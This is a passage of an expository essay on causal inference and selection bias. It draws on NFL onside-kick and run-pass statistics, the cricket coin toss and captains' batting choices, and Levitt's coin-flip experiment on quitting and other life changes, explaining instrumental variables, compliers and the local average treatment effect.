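Economists face the same problem when they forecast the effects of government policy. In *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (1980), Thomas Sargent imagined an observer who has noticed that Houston always punts on fourth down in its own territory and can safely predict that it will do so against a new opponent. If the league gave teams six downs instead of four, the prediction would fail because fourth down would no longer be the last. The blogger himaginary (2017), in *アメフトがミクロ的基礎付けについて教えてくれること*, presents this passage alongside a reply by the economics writer Chris Dillow. Dillow accepts the argument for big policy changes but doubts it for many smaller ones, since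 people have better things to do than follow every change. A team that went from one surprise kick in three years to one a year would probably see little response.

### The kickoff rules change

In 2018 the league changed the kickoff rules to reduce injuries. It banned the running start and required five players on each side of the kicker, where teams had been able to put six on the side they were kicking towards. The change came from the league rather than from the strategy of kicking or receiving teams, so it offers a rough natural experiment.

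By the league's count, kicking teams historically recovered 12 per cent of expected onside kicks. From the start of 2018 to the fourth week of 2019, they recovered 6.1 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is lower than Burke's 20 per cent, possibly because Burke's definition would count a surprise kick in the second quarter as expected if the kicking team had little chance of winning.

Salisbury Post's *Successful onside kicks have nearly disappeared* reported that kicking teams had recovered three of 34 onside kicks by late November 2018, against 13 of 55 the year before. That difference is about two standard errors, so one season would not have settled whether the recovery rate had fallen. But CBS Sports' *NFL's next act in reinvigorating special teams* reports that the rate for all onside kicks was 19.5 per cent from 2000 to 2017 and 8.7 per cent from 2018 to 2023. Selection can explain little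 of the fall in the rate for kicks the opponent expects, because a team that is losing with a minute left has to kick onside whatever its chances.

Coaches do have a choice about surprise kicks, and they tried only five in 2018. If they had given up their least promising attempts, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often. Instead, the recovery rate in Cardozo's data for close games fell from nearly 45 per cent before 2018 to 21 per cent afterwards. With about five attempts a season, the later rate has a standard error of about 8 points, but it is still well below every break-even rate analysts had calculated. Bullard's advice to kick onside more often had a sound basis for at most two seasons.

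The league also considered replacing the onside kick with a single play from scrimmage, which meant forecasting the success of something no team had done. NFL Football Operations' *Why Fourth-and-15 from the 25* (2020) used third and fourth downs in close games from 2002 to 2018 to estimate that a fourth and 17 would match the old recovery rate for expected onside kicks, which it put at 13.2 per cent. The league chose a fourth and 15 for a trial in the Pro Bowl, an exhibition game. The forecast has the same weakness as Romer's use of third downs, because a team facing third and 17 may settle for a short gain and then punt. Its success rate therefore probably understates how often it would gain 17 yards if it had to.

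The redesigned kickoff in 2024 ended surprise onside kicks by requiring teams to declare them in advance. That season, only a team losing in the fourth quarter could declare one. In 2025, a losing team could do so at any time. NFL (2026) lists a new rule for the 2026 season that lets the kicking team declare an onside kick at any time, and NBC Sports' *NFL will allow onside kicks any time, any score* confirms that this includes teams that are tied or ahead. Sports Illustrated's *Explaining five new NFL rules for 2026 season* gives the same history. Surprise attempts are still illegal, as is crowding players onto one side, according to CBS Sports' *NFL Competition Committee approves five rule changes for 2026 season*.

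Because onside kicks are now declared, the receivers always stay up for them and always drop back for deep kicks. By Burke's values, a declared onside kick with a 6.1 per cent recovery rate is worth about −1.9 points, 1.2 less than a deep kick. Those values predate the new kickoff, but a deep kick would have to be nearly as bad as a failed onside kick for the two choices to be worth the same. NBC Sports expects teams to make almost no use of their new freedom.

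Passes and Patterns describes a 2004 analysis by Harold Sackrowitz, which found that a leading team should sometimes kick onside late in the game because recovering the ball would let it run out the clock. The 2026 rule again permits leading teams to do this. However, Sackrowitz's calculation ignored the field position lost on a failed kick, and teams recovered far more onside kicks at the time.

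### Running and passing

The same logic applies to running and passing. If a team mixes the two in a given situation, game theory predicts that they are worth the same on average. If passing were worth more, the team should pass more often until the defence adjusted and the advantage disappeared.

Kovash and Levitt, who dispute that NFL teams mix in this way, tested the prediction on 127,885 plays from the 2001 to 2005 seasons. They measured how much each play changed the score expected at half-time, compared with the average play from the same down, distance and field position. Passes were worth 0.066 points more than runs. The gap was 0.075 points when they compared only plays between the same offence and defence and adjusted for the score and other conditions.

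Teams passed on 56 per cent of about 60 plays a game. If they had passed on 70 per cent and kept the whole advantage of 0.075 points a pass, the 8.4 extra passes would have added 0.63 points a game, or about ten a season. Kovash and Levitt called this an upper bound, because defences would respond to the extra passes. The forecast that applies 60 per cent to every onside kick also leaves out the opponent's response.

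The gap shows a mistake only if the runs and passes came in comparable situations. Suppose a team has 100 plays with a healthy quarterback and 100 with an injured one. With the healthy quarterback, runs and passes are both worth +0.10 points, and the team passes 70 times. With the injured one, both are worth −0.10, and it passes 40 times. Passes then average (7 − 4) ÷ 110 = +0.027 points and runs (3 − 6) ÷ 90 = −0.033. The gap is 0.06, almost what Kovash and Levitt found in the raw data, although the team could not gain by changing any call.

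Their comparison within pairs of teams rules out some explanations of this kind, but not factors that vary from play to play. Lopez names the quarterback's health and the defence's formation and personnel as examples. Such factors would have to be very strong to produce the whole gap. In the invented example, the quarterback's health changes the value of a play by 0.20 points, about five times the effect of playing at home, which Kovash and Levitt put at 0.041. Teams that are ahead also run to use up the clock, which reduces their scoring but helps them win. That cannot be the main reason for the gap, because the advantage of passing was larger in the first half than in the second.

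Kovash and Levitt's data on baseball pitches show how much pooling can matter. Batters did much better against fastballs than against changeups, slower pitches meant to deceive, by 0.094 on a standard measure of batting. More than half of this gap disappeared when the two researchers compared pitches thrown at the same count of balls and strikes. Pitchers throw fastballs almost 95 per cent of the time when they are furthest behind in the count, and batters do well then anyway. Adjusting for who was pitching and batting widened the gap again. In soccer, *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* found that most players who met the same opponents repeatedly behaved as the theory predicts, but appeared not to when different opponents were treated as alike.

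Kovash and Levitt have stronger evidence of a mistake in the order in which teams call plays. A team was almost 10 percentage points less likely to pass if it had passed on the previous play, and the tendency to switch was strongest after a play that went badly. Unobserved conditions cannot easily explain this, because a quarterback's good day or a weak defender would last for several plays and make a pass more likely after a pass. By their estimate, a defence that anticipated the switching could save about one point a game, more than the 0.63 points that offences could gain by passing more.

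## The cricket toss: chance decides who chooses

A cricket match traditionally begins with a coin toss, and the captain who wins it decides which side bats first. Chance therefore determines which captain chooses, whereas no league makes teams kick onside at random.

One side bats, trying to score runs, while the other bowls the ball and fields it. Then they swap, and the side with more runs wins. *The economics of cricket* (Gregory-Smith, Paton and Sacheti, 2019) describes three international formats. In a *one-day international*, each side bats once, for up to 50 overs of six balls, and the match takes seven or eight hours. A *Twenty20* match has 20 overs a side and takes three or four hours. In a *Test match*, which lasts up to five days, each side can bat twice, and many Tests end in a draw.

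Which side bats first matters because conditions change during a match. Borooah (2023) gives the usual reasoning in *Chance and Cricketing Outcomes*. The pitch, the strip of ground on which the ball bounces, cracks and wears over a Test match, so batting is hardest on the last day, and the side that bats first can avoid batting then. In the shorter formats the pitch changes little, and the side batting second benefits from knowing how many runs it needs. In *day-night matches*, which start in daylight and finish under floodlights, evening dew also helps the side batting second by making the ball harder to bowl.

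A captain has to decide before play starts, so batting first and bowling first are both gambles on how the conditions will change and how well the two sides will cope. Neither is clearly riskier, so the labels "risky" and "safe" don't fit here.

### What the coin makes random

The coin decides which captain chooses who bats first, but not what that captain chooses. Strong and weak sides are equally likely to win the toss, so an analyst can compare sides that won it with sides that lost it. Lal, Willis and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetry in Cricket*, checked whether the coin was fair. Home sides had won 50.8 per cent of 6,377 tosses, which is consistent with luck. Sides that shared a nationality with at least two of the umpires had won 51.3 per cent of 4,044 tosses, and a fair coin would produce a share at least that high about one time in ten.

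Comparing captains who chose to bat with captains who chose to field reintroduces selection bias. Borooah reports that when India's men won the toss, they won 1.46 Tests for every one they lost if they batted first, and only 0.45 if they bowled first, and concludes that bowling first usually backfired. But India bowled first in at most about a quarter of these matches, and its captains may have done so mostly on pitches where India would have struggled either way. Sood and Willis (2016), in *Fairly Random*, call this error post-treatment bias. The captain decides after the toss, with both sides' strengths in mind, so matches grouped by that decision are no longer randomly assigned.

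Barry (2013), in *Why captains should field first in day ODIs*, counted the results of one-day internationals between the top eight sides since 2000. The percentages are the share of matches that the toss winner won.

| | Day matches | Day-night matches |
|---|---|---|
| Won the toss and batted | 55 wins, 90 losses (38%) | 165 wins, 123 losses (57%) |
| Won the toss and fielded | 114 wins, 89 losses (56%) | 44 wins, 37 losses (54%) |
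| All toss winners | 169 wins, 179 losses (49%) | 209 wins, 160 losses (57%) |

Only the bottom row is a clean comparison. Winning the toss helped in day-night matches, where toss winners won 57 per cent of the time, about two and a half standard errors above half. In day matches it made no detectable difference.

Barry advised captains never to bat first in a day match, because those who did won only 38 per cent of the time. The counts alone can't support this advice. Suppose that batting order made no difference, that weak sides won 40 per cent of their matches and strong sides 60 per cent, and that weak sides chose to bat first four times in five and strong sides one time in five. Captains who chose to bat would then win 44 per cent of the time, and captains who chose to field would win 56 per cent. Toss winners as a whole would win exactly half, because weak and strong sides win the toss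 equally often. Barry's day matches follow the same pattern with a wider gap.

### Captains who agree when they shouldn't

*Rational Adversaries?* (Bhaskar, 2009) tests captains' choices without needing to know which choice is right. A one-day match has one winner, so whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Suppose side A would win 55 per cent of the time batting first and 45 per cent batting second. Side B would then also win 55 per cent of the time batting first and 45 per cent batting second, so both captains should want to bat first. On a pitch that favours fielding first, both should want to field. If the captains agree on which side should bat first, one of them is making a mistake.

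Captains can easily end up agreeing on who should bat first if each thinks only about his own side. Suppose A usually makes 240 runs batting first and 250 batting second, while B makes 270 batting first and 240 batting second. Each side scores more when B bats first, so both captains may prefer that order. But it leaves A 20 runs behind (250 against 270), whereas the sides would be level at 240 if A batted first. A should bat first, even though it scores 10 fewer runs that way, because B then scores 30 fewer.

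The coaching site PitchVision gives what looks like a real case in *Are you sure skipper?* It says the West Indies of the 1970s often chose to bowl first because their bowlers were so strong, while opponents with weaker bowlers often won the toss and chose to bat. Both captains therefore wanted the West Indies to bowl first, and they can't both have been right.

Nobody records what the losing captain would have chosen, but the toss is random, so the matches in which A wins it take place, on average, on the same kinds of pitch as those in which B wins it. If both captains choose consistently, A should choose to bat first after winning the toss as often as B does after winning it. If A bats first 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, then in at least 40 per cent of their matches both captains must want B to bat first. Bhaskar found significant evidence of inconsistency in one-day cricket,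 with captains often agreeing on who should bat first.

Private information could explain some of this. A captain who knows his best bowler has a sore shoulder may sensibly want something different from what his opponent expects. So it matters whether the choices also led to losses.

### What the choices cost

Bhaskar estimated that captains who won the toss often chose badly enough to reduce their side's chance of winning, which surprised him in a game with so much competition and so many opportunities to learn. According to PitchVision's account of his figures for daytime one-day internationals, sides that won the toss won 44 per cent of their matches when they batted first and about 50 per cent when they bowled first.

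Weaker sides may choose to bat more often, which would produce a low win rate for captains who bat even if the choice did no harm. In the invented example with weak and strong sides, toss winners won 44 per cent of matches when they batted and 56 per cent when they fielded, which balanced out at 50. In Bhaskar's figures, the win rate for fielding isn't high enough to offset the 44 per cent for batting. If captains chose each option about equally often, toss winners won about 47 per cent of their matches and toss losers 53. Differences in strength can't explain that gap, because weak sides are no more likely to win the toss. Luck might, as 47 per cent over 1,000 matches would be about two standard errors below half.

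The economist Seamus Hogan reported similar results with a different method on the blog Offsetting Behaviour (2014). In 1,294 one-day internationals from 2002 to 2014, the side batting second won 53 per cent of the time and the side that won the toss won 51 per cent. Hogan thought this made no sense, because captains would have done better by always choosing to field.

The raw numbers are weaker evidence than they look. When a toss winner fields first, the same side counts in both percentages, so the two-point gap comes entirely from captains who chose to bat. They lost about 26 more matches than they won. If they made that choice in 650 matches, luck alone would often produce a difference that size.

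Hogan found that adjusting for ability made the advantage of batting second larger, because Australia, the best side of the period, batted first more often than others. This makes it less likely that weak sides choosing to bat explain Barry's counts. Hogan then used the first 647 matches to estimate when batting first was the better choice, and checked the estimates against the other 647. Sides won more often than predicted when their captain had made the better choice according to the model, and less often when he hadn't. The captains had seen the pitch and knew the players' current form, and the model included neither. If this private information had been guiding the captains well, their sides should have won more often than predicted when they departed from the model.

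In an earlier post, *(Ir)Rational Expectations in Cricket* (2012), Hogan argued that toss winners should win more than half their matches whichever option they choose. That holds only if strong and weak sides choose alike. The post reports that New Zealand won 64 of 135 matches when opponents made it bat first but only 36 of 127 when it chose to. New Zealand batted first in both groups, so the difference must come from the opponents, the conditions or luck. Its captains may have chosen to bat at the wrong times, or mostly against stronger teams.

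Hogan suggested two reasons for the mistakes. One is that captains forget that the opponents' strengths matter as much as their own. The other is that they misread high scores. Sides that score heavily when batting first usually win, but a heavy score can come from good batting or from an easy pitch, and an easy pitch helps the other side just as much. A captain who sees an easy pitch may therefore overrate batting first. The pitch is a confounder, and most cricket data don't include it. In a thesis that Hogan supervised, *An Economic Analysis of Ability, Strategy and Fairness in ODI Cricket*, Brooker (2010) developed a way to infer the conditions from first-innings scores and their relationship to winning.

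### Evening dew and worn pitches

Batting first seems to give a real advantage in day-night matches. *To Bat or Not to Bat* (Dawson, Morley and colleagues, 2008) studied day-night one-day internationals from 1979 to 2005, allowing for team quality. Winning the toss and batting first raised the probability of winning by 31 per cent, while winning it and bowling first gave no advantage. If the 31 per cent is relative to the side that lost the toss, it means winning about 57 per cent of the time instead of 43, which agrees with Barry's counts.

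Sood and Willis criticise this study for splitting the toss winners by what they chose. The criticism is right in principle, but it probably matters little here. In Barry's day-night matches, 78 per cent of the randomly selected toss winners batted. Those who batted won 57 per cent of the time, as did toss winners as a whole. In day matches, where captains divided more evenly, the same split could mislead badly.

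Lal and colleagues have much more data, from 35,357 men's and women's matches over 150 years. Toss winners won 39.2 per cent of the matches and lost 37.4 per cent, a difference of 1.8 percentage points, with most of the rest drawn. The effect was almost zero in daytime limited-overs matches, 3.3 points in day-night ones and 4.9 in Tests (4.7 in the paper's detailed results).

Batting order can matter even if winning the toss has no effect on results. Suppose the better option gives a side a 55 per cent chance of winning and the worse one 45 per cent. If captains always picked the better option, toss winners would win 55 per cent of their matches. If they picked it 60 per cent of the time, toss winners would win 51 per cent, and if they did no better than guessing, toss winners would win 50 per cent. Lal and colleagues say that they measured how much teams have gained from the toss, which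 may be much less than they could have gained. They also explain that the toss can't serve as an instrument for batting first because winning it leads some captains to bat and others to field.

Lal and colleagues found a larger gain among captains who elected to field. These captains won 3.9 percentage points more of their matches than they lost, against 0.2 for captains who elected to bat. They therefore attribute 94 per cent of the toss effect to fielding first. But the captains chose whether to field or bat, so the two groups of sides may differ in strength, and a small difference could account for the whole gap. If both choices were worth 1.8 points, the same figures would appear if the sides that fielded were strong enough to add 2.1 points to their margin and the sides that batted were weak enough to lose 1.6 from theirs.

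The choice of matches also changes the results. In an earlier version of the same research, Sood and Willis estimated the toss effect at 2.9 points in daytime one-day matches and 5.9 in day-night ones. Their data included domestic one-day cricket, which the 2023 study left out, and the 2023 figures combine one-day matches with Twenty20.

The toss effect also varies by period. In Tests, it was close to zero from 2001 to 2010 and 14.5 points in the following decade, an effect that luck alone would rarely produce in 447 matches. In one-day internationals, it was about −4 points in the 1990s and +3 in the 2000s, both close to zero given the number of matches. *Home team advantage in international cricket* (Kumar, Malik and Balasubramanian, 2026) found no toss effect in men's Tests from 2019 to 2024. But it covered only 179 Tests, so the difference between toss winners and losers has a standard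 error of about 7 points, and the result is compatible with an effect as large as the average in the longer record.

### Twenty20 and the fear of criticism

The first Twenty20 international took place in 2005, so researchers could follow captains' choices from the beginning. Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2016), in *Managerial Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied all 301 matches with a winner up to May 2013. Toss winners won about 52 per cent of them. Those who chose to bat won slightly under 52 per cent, and those who chose to bowl won slightly over 51 per cent.

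Winning the toss seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the strength of the teams. A fair coin can't favour strong teams, so strong teams must have won more than their share of tosses in this sample by luck. That can easily happen in 301 matches, which are also too few to detect an advantage of two or three points.

In the matches under floodlights, toss winners won only 44 per cent, while sides that batted first won almost 57 per cent. The gap comes entirely from captains who won the toss and fielded, so they must have lost far more often than they won. In Bhaskar's daytime matches, by contrast, the captains who won the toss and batted did badly.

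Captains nevertheless chose to bat first more often over time, in 49 per cent of the first hundred matches and more than 60 per cent of the later ones. Sacheti and colleagues suggest that they were protecting themselves, because commentators traditionally favour batting first and blame captains who bowl and lose. Nasser Hussain, who put Australia in to bat in a Test in 2002 and lost, said that people had labelled it "the biggest mistake I made as England captain". The researchers based this explanation on the captains' choices and had no measure of how much criticism captains expected.

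The habit has since reversed. Good Areas' *Why teams win the toss and bowl in T20* reports that Twenty20 captains who have won the toss since the start of 2023 have batted first only 37 per cent of the time, although sides batting first have won more than 47 per cent of matches. Good Areas finds the two figures hard to reconcile, but if fielding first gives even a small advantage in most conditions, captains should choose it in most matches. The 47 per cent is also affected by selection, since it depends on which sides ended up batting first.

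### Tossing for the batting order

Lal and colleagues suggest that umpires could toss a coin to decide which side must bat first. Because the order would be random, analysts could compare sides that batted first with sides that fielded first without worrying about why they did so. They could make the same comparison within day-night matches or on any type of pitch, as long as someone had recorded the type before the toss.

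From 2016 to 2019, English cricket's County Championship let the visiting side choose to bowl first and held a toss only if the visitors declined. The governing board had decided on this rule in 2015, and the toss became compulsory again after the 2019 season. Because the visitors made the choice in every match without a toss, a comparison of sides that chose with sides that didn't would mostly compare visitors with hosts.

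Lal and colleagues also propose an auction, in which each captain bids a number of runs to add to the other side's total and the higher bidder chooses. This would show what captains think the choice is worth. But the right to choose would no longer be random, because it would go to whichever captain valued it more.

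## Letting a coin decide: Levitt's experiment on life changes

Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago and co-author of the study of running and passing, ran an experiment in which each side of a coin came with an instruction, unlike a cricket toss, which only decides who gets to choose. He first described the experiment in a working paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final article online in 2020 and in print in 2021.

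In January 2013 Levitt opened a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question from a list, such as "Should I quit my job?", filled in a short survey and tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant making no change for at least that long. Visitors promised to follow the result, according to Guo (2016) in *This well-known economist asked people to flip a coin*, but nobody could force them to. In about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses.

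Levitt surveyed people two and six months after their toss, asking whether they had made the change and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. About 30 per cent of them had named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed too. He used outside raters' scores of each decision's importance to separate ten important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, from less important ones, such as getting a tattoo.

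Levitt deliberately recruited undecided people because he wanted to know whether divorce, for example, would be right for someone who was close to choosing it. Forcing 500 of 1,000 ordinary married couples to divorce would instead show the average effect of divorce, including on happy couples, for whom it might be devastating.

### People who changed and people who got heads

Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about one point happier than people who had not, regardless of how the coin landed. Selection can bias this comparison, as it can the success rate of fourth-down attempts. The people who changed were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married, and they must also have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure. Levitt thought the bias could go either way, since a good job offer and an unbearable boss both make someone more likely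 to quit.

Even if the raw comparison were unbiased, it could not show that people are too cautious, just as a coach's high success rate cannot. If people always made the right choice about their jobs, those who quit would still be happier, on average, for having quit.

Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails removes the first problem. They were sorted at random, so before the toss the two groups were alike on average in everything, recorded or not. If the heads group is later happier by more than chance would explain, the toss must have caused the difference.

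Most people did not let the coin decide. On important decisions, people who got heads were only 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. The difference in happiness between the two groups therefore greatly understates the effect of the change on the people the coin swayed.

### Dividing one effect by the other

The toss can serve as an instrument for the change, because it was random, it shifted whether people changed, and it plausibly affected their happiness in no other way. The estimate is a ratio, which economists call the Wald estimator:

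effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions at six months, the denominator of the ratio is 0.112 and Levitt's estimate is 2.153. He does not report the numerator, but it must be about 2.153 × 0.112 = 0.24 points of happiness.

For every 100 people who got heads and 100 who got tails, the heads group had 24 more points of happiness in total, and 11.2 more of its members made the change. If the toss affected happiness only by causing those extra changes, they raised happiness by an average of about 2.15 points each.

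| Important decisions | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, people who changed minus people who did not | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Happiness, heads minus tails (implied) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Share who changed, heads minus tails | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratio estimate of the effect of changing | 0.55 | 2.15 |
| Standard error of the ratio estimate | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The ratio estimate is not clearly different from zero at two months, but it is at six months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. That interval includes the raw difference of 1.01, so the raw comparison may have been accurate, but it could not have established the effect of changing on its own. For less important decisions, the raw difference at six months still favoured changing, by 0.19 points, but the ratio estimate was −0.08.

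### Compliers

Researchers divide people in such an experiment by what they would do after each coin result. *Always-takers* would make the change after either result, and *never-takers* would make it after neither. *Compliers* would make it after heads but not tails, and *defiers* would make it after tails but not heads.

Nobody can tell which type a person is, because each person sees only one result. Someone who got heads and quit might be a complier or an always-taker. But if there are no defiers, we can estimate the size of each group. At two months, across all decisions, about half of the people who got heads had made the change, compared with about a quarter of those who got tails. So about a quarter were always-takers, half were never-takers, and a quarter were compliers.

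Guo puts the share of participants swayed by the coin at 13 per cent, about half the share of compliers. A complier follows the coin whichever way it lands, but half the time it lands on what he would have done anyway, so the coin changed the behaviour of only about half the compliers.

The always-takers and never-takers behave the same way after heads and tails, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. The ratio therefore estimates the effect on compliers only, which economists call the *local average treatment effect* (LATE).

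Guido Imbens, who worked out this interpretation with Joshua Angrist, sets out its conditions in *Instrumental Variables* (2014). The instrument must be as good as random, it must affect the outcome only through the choice (the *exclusion restriction*), there must be no defiers, and the instrument must change some people's choices. *Labour by Design* (2022), a survey of the work of Angrist, Imbens and David Card, remarks that flipping a coin for each person easily meets every condition but the last. That is true of a coin nobody cares about, but Levitt needed people to care about theirs, which puts the other conditions in some doubt.

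### Whether the coin itself changed people's mood

The estimate divides the toss's effect on happiness by 0.112, so any part of that effect that does not come through the change is multiplied by about nine. If getting heads made people 0.1 points happier on average, whether or not they made the change, that would add about 0.9 points to the estimate.

One such effect that Levitt names is that people might exaggerate their happiness when they had obeyed the coin. He says he will test for this, but the article reports no separate test. Some of his other results are evidence against getting heads itself generally raising reported happiness. Such an effect should have been strongest soon after the toss, but the difference between people who got heads and people who got tails was only 0.06 points at two months. It should also have appeared in less important decisions, but there people who got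 heads were no happier than people who got tails. A subtler effect could still exist. For example, someone who got heads on ending a relationship and then stayed might go on doubting it for months, which would make the benefit of leaving look smaller than it was.

Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, found that using a coin or a similar aid strengthens people's feelings about their options. They argue that people imagine the suggested option more vividly, notice whether they like it, and decide on that feeling. This could create defiers, who do the opposite of what the coin suggests. A man who dreads both staying in his job and leaving it might stay if the coin tells him to quit, because he pictures himself unemployed, but quit if it tells him to stay, because he pictures another ten years at the same desk.

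Defiers enter the ratio with a minus sign. Suppose 15 per cent of people were compliers who gained 1 point from changing, and 4 per cent were defiers who lost 2.2 points. The ratio would be (0.15 × 1 + 0.04 × 2.2) ÷ (0.15 − 0.04), or about 2.2, which is close to Levitt's estimate but more than twice what the compliers gained. Imbens points out that a few defiers barely affect the estimate when compliers greatly outnumber them, but with only 11 percentage points between the groups, a small share of defiers could distort it. The later study *This outcome feels right!* found that people's reactions to a toss reflect preferences they had stated earlier. That suggests most people who ignore the coin are always-takers or never-takers, who would do the same after either result.

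### Missing answers and self-reported happiness

The important decisions account for 8,026 tosses, but the six-month estimate uses only 2,874 responses, partly because the experiment ended before some people's second survey was due. Dropout biases the ratio only if the people who reply after heads are a different mix from those who reply after tails. Levitt used the friends' surveys to look for this.

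People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. Among participants whose behaviour was reported by a friend, 75 per cent of those who had followed the coin replied at six months, against 68 per cent of those who had not. Levitt calculates that this difference could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent effect on changing. He says it could bias the ratio up or down. If the extra respondents resembled the average participant, the ratio of 2.15 would be a mixture of the true effect and the raw difference of 1.01, and the true effect would be about 2.6.

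A more serious possibility is that people replied more often when heads had turned out well or tails had turned out badly. Levitt found no sign of this for important decisions, although he did for less important ones at six months. The check is not very sensitive, because it compares response rates in four groups totalling only 478 people. It put the extra tendency of happy people to reply after heads at −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.5. If people of above-average happiness scored about 3.5 points higher than the rest, a true figure of 10 percentage points would account for half of the 2.15 estimate. The data cannot rule that out, but they make it unlikely that this bias accounts for the whole estimate.

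The happiness scores are self-reported, and someone who has left a partner may need to believe it was the right thing to do. But in the 323 cases where both the participant and a friend replied at six months, people who had made a change were 1.34 points happier by their own ratings and 1.41 points happier by their friends'. Guo objects that someone who can fool himself can fool his friends. The friends' ratings also support only the raw comparison, because the ratio estimated from these cases has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

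### Quitting, breaking up and moving house

News reports focused on quitting a job, which had an estimated gain of 5.2 points, and breaking up, which had an estimated gain of 2.7. *Randomised experiment* (2018), a commentary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called these gains "ludicrously, insanely big". Because the scale ends at 10, a gain of 5.2 means that compliers who stayed in their jobs must have averaged less than 5, while the typical respondent was at about 7.

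Getting heads raised the share who quit by only 7 percentage points. Among the 908 people who answered that question at six months, that is about 64 compliers, so a few unusual people could change the estimate a lot. Economists call an instrument with so little influence *weak*. In the most extreme case, moving house at two months, the coin changed the share who moved by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by a number so close to zero gave an estimated gain of 56 points, with a standard error of 451.

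80,000 Hours also points out that Levitt tested many decisions and that readers hear mostly about the largest results. He reported six-month estimates for 20 decisions, and two were significant at the 5 per cent level. If none of the decisions had any effect, about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. The pooled estimate for important decisions is less affected by this problem, since Levitt used outside ratings to determine which decisions counted as important and got similar results with a continuous measure of importance.

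80,000 Hours also argues that such large gains at six months should have been visible at two months. One explanation, proposed after the result was known, is that quitting may be unpleasant at first and beneficial later. The estimated gain was 3.1 points for people earning more than $50,000 a year and 0.6 for people earning less. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but people with savings can probably get through a few bad months more easily.

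No replication or reanalysis of the experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The commentary *Quitting vs Grit* calls Levitt's study the only good-faith attempt to answer the question rigorously. Levitt could not easily extend it, because the participants can now read about its purpose. So nobody knows whether the gain lasted beyond six months.

### Why it is cheap to randomise close calls

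Levitt's design suits risky decisions because it randomises cases in which the two options look about equally good. Suppose again that a coach judges every fourth down perfectly, that his chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and that a success is worth +1, a failure −1 and a kick 0. Tossing a coin on every fourth down instead of using his judgement would lose him an average of 0.25 per play. Tossing it only when the chance was between 40 and 60 per cent would lose him an average of 0.05 on those plays, or 0.01 per play overall.

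Researchers can formalise the same idea in a *tie-breaker design*, which treats the clearest cases, leaves the weakest untreated and uses a lottery for those in the middle. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, mention a study of student aid in Nebraska that worked this way. They also mention a milk trial in Scottish schools, described in 1931, in which some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most. That may have been the best use of the milk, but it made the effect much harder to measure. A lottery among the borderline children might have allowed the schools to help the neediest and still measure the effect.

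Owen and Varian worked out the trade-off between information and lost benefit in a simple model where the benefit of treatment rises steadily with a person's rank. Randomising everyone gives 4 times as much information as a sharp cut-off, and randomising only the middle half gives 2.3 times as much. By their formulas, randomising the middle half provides 44 per cent of the extra information gained by randomising everyone, with 25 per cent of the lost benefit. Randomising only the middle fifth provides about 8 per cent of the extra information, with 4 per cent of the lost benefit. Randomising close calls therefore sacrifices little benefit, but a narrow band of them needs a large sample. Levitt had thousands of tosses, but his confidence intervals were still wide because most people ignored the coin.

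The close calls are also the marginal cases. Zhou and Opacic (2022) point out in *Marginal Interventional Effects* that real policy changes also often alter the choices of only the few people near the margin.

Unlike the raw comparison, Levitt's estimate can indicate whether people were too cautious. If people judged correctly when to make a change, those who were undecided would do equally well either way, and the compliers' gain would be zero. A gain of 2.15 points means that people were too cautious, provided they were trying to maximise their happiness at six months. They may have had other aims. A woman who knows she would be happier divorced might be undecided because of her children. 80,000 Hours notes that the experiment measured nothing about partners, colleagues or children.

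### People who had already decided

Levitt concluded from the result that people who cannot decide should "choose the action that represents a change", as he put it in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press. The experiment does not support extending this rule to people who can decide. The never-takers all kept their jobs and partners and the always-takers all left theirs, so there is no record of how either group would have felt after the opposite choice. Any estimate for either group has to come from an assumption.

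Imbens shows how little an experiment can reveal about people other than compliers, those whose choices it changed. In an American experiment, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. About 12 per cent of the patients were compliers, nearly the same share as for the important decisions in Levitt's experiment. Among them, vaccination cut flu-related hospital visits by an estimated 12.5 percentage points. For all patients together, without further assumptions, the data were compatible with anything from a cut of 24 points to a rise of 64.

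Some economists therefore see little use in such estimates. Imbens quotes Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." Imbens replies that the LATE is a second-best answer, like the result of a drug trial that enrolled only men, which researchers should report as a result for men. Deaton's complaint applies more to the flu letters than to Levitt's coin, because patients whose vaccination depended on a letter to their doctor are of no particular interest, while people who would let a coin decide are very similar to the undecided people who want advice.

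Levitt recruited mostly through social media linked to *Freakonomics*, the popular book he co-wrote, and his participants tended to be young, male and highly educated. He doubted that many people would be willing to toss a coin over a major decision. It may be more common than he thought, since *This outcome feels right!* cites a survey in which about 46 per cent of a German sample said they had flipped a coin to overcome indecision. Levitt also considered whether his participants were unusually slow to make obvious changes, which would inflate their gains. He rejected the idea because such people should have been happier within two months, but that is weak evidence if the benefits of a change take longer to appear.

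People's stated certainty was a poor guide to whether the coin could sway them. Among those who gave themselves a 100 per cent chance of making the change, about 80 per cent had made it six months after tossing heads, compared with 65 per cent after tails. In the working paper, the estimated gain was 2.7 points for people who had leaned strongly one way and 1.8 for the more uncertain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone in the experiment had gone to a website to toss a coin, so they were all much closer to the margin than, for example, someone who has never considered leaving a marriage.

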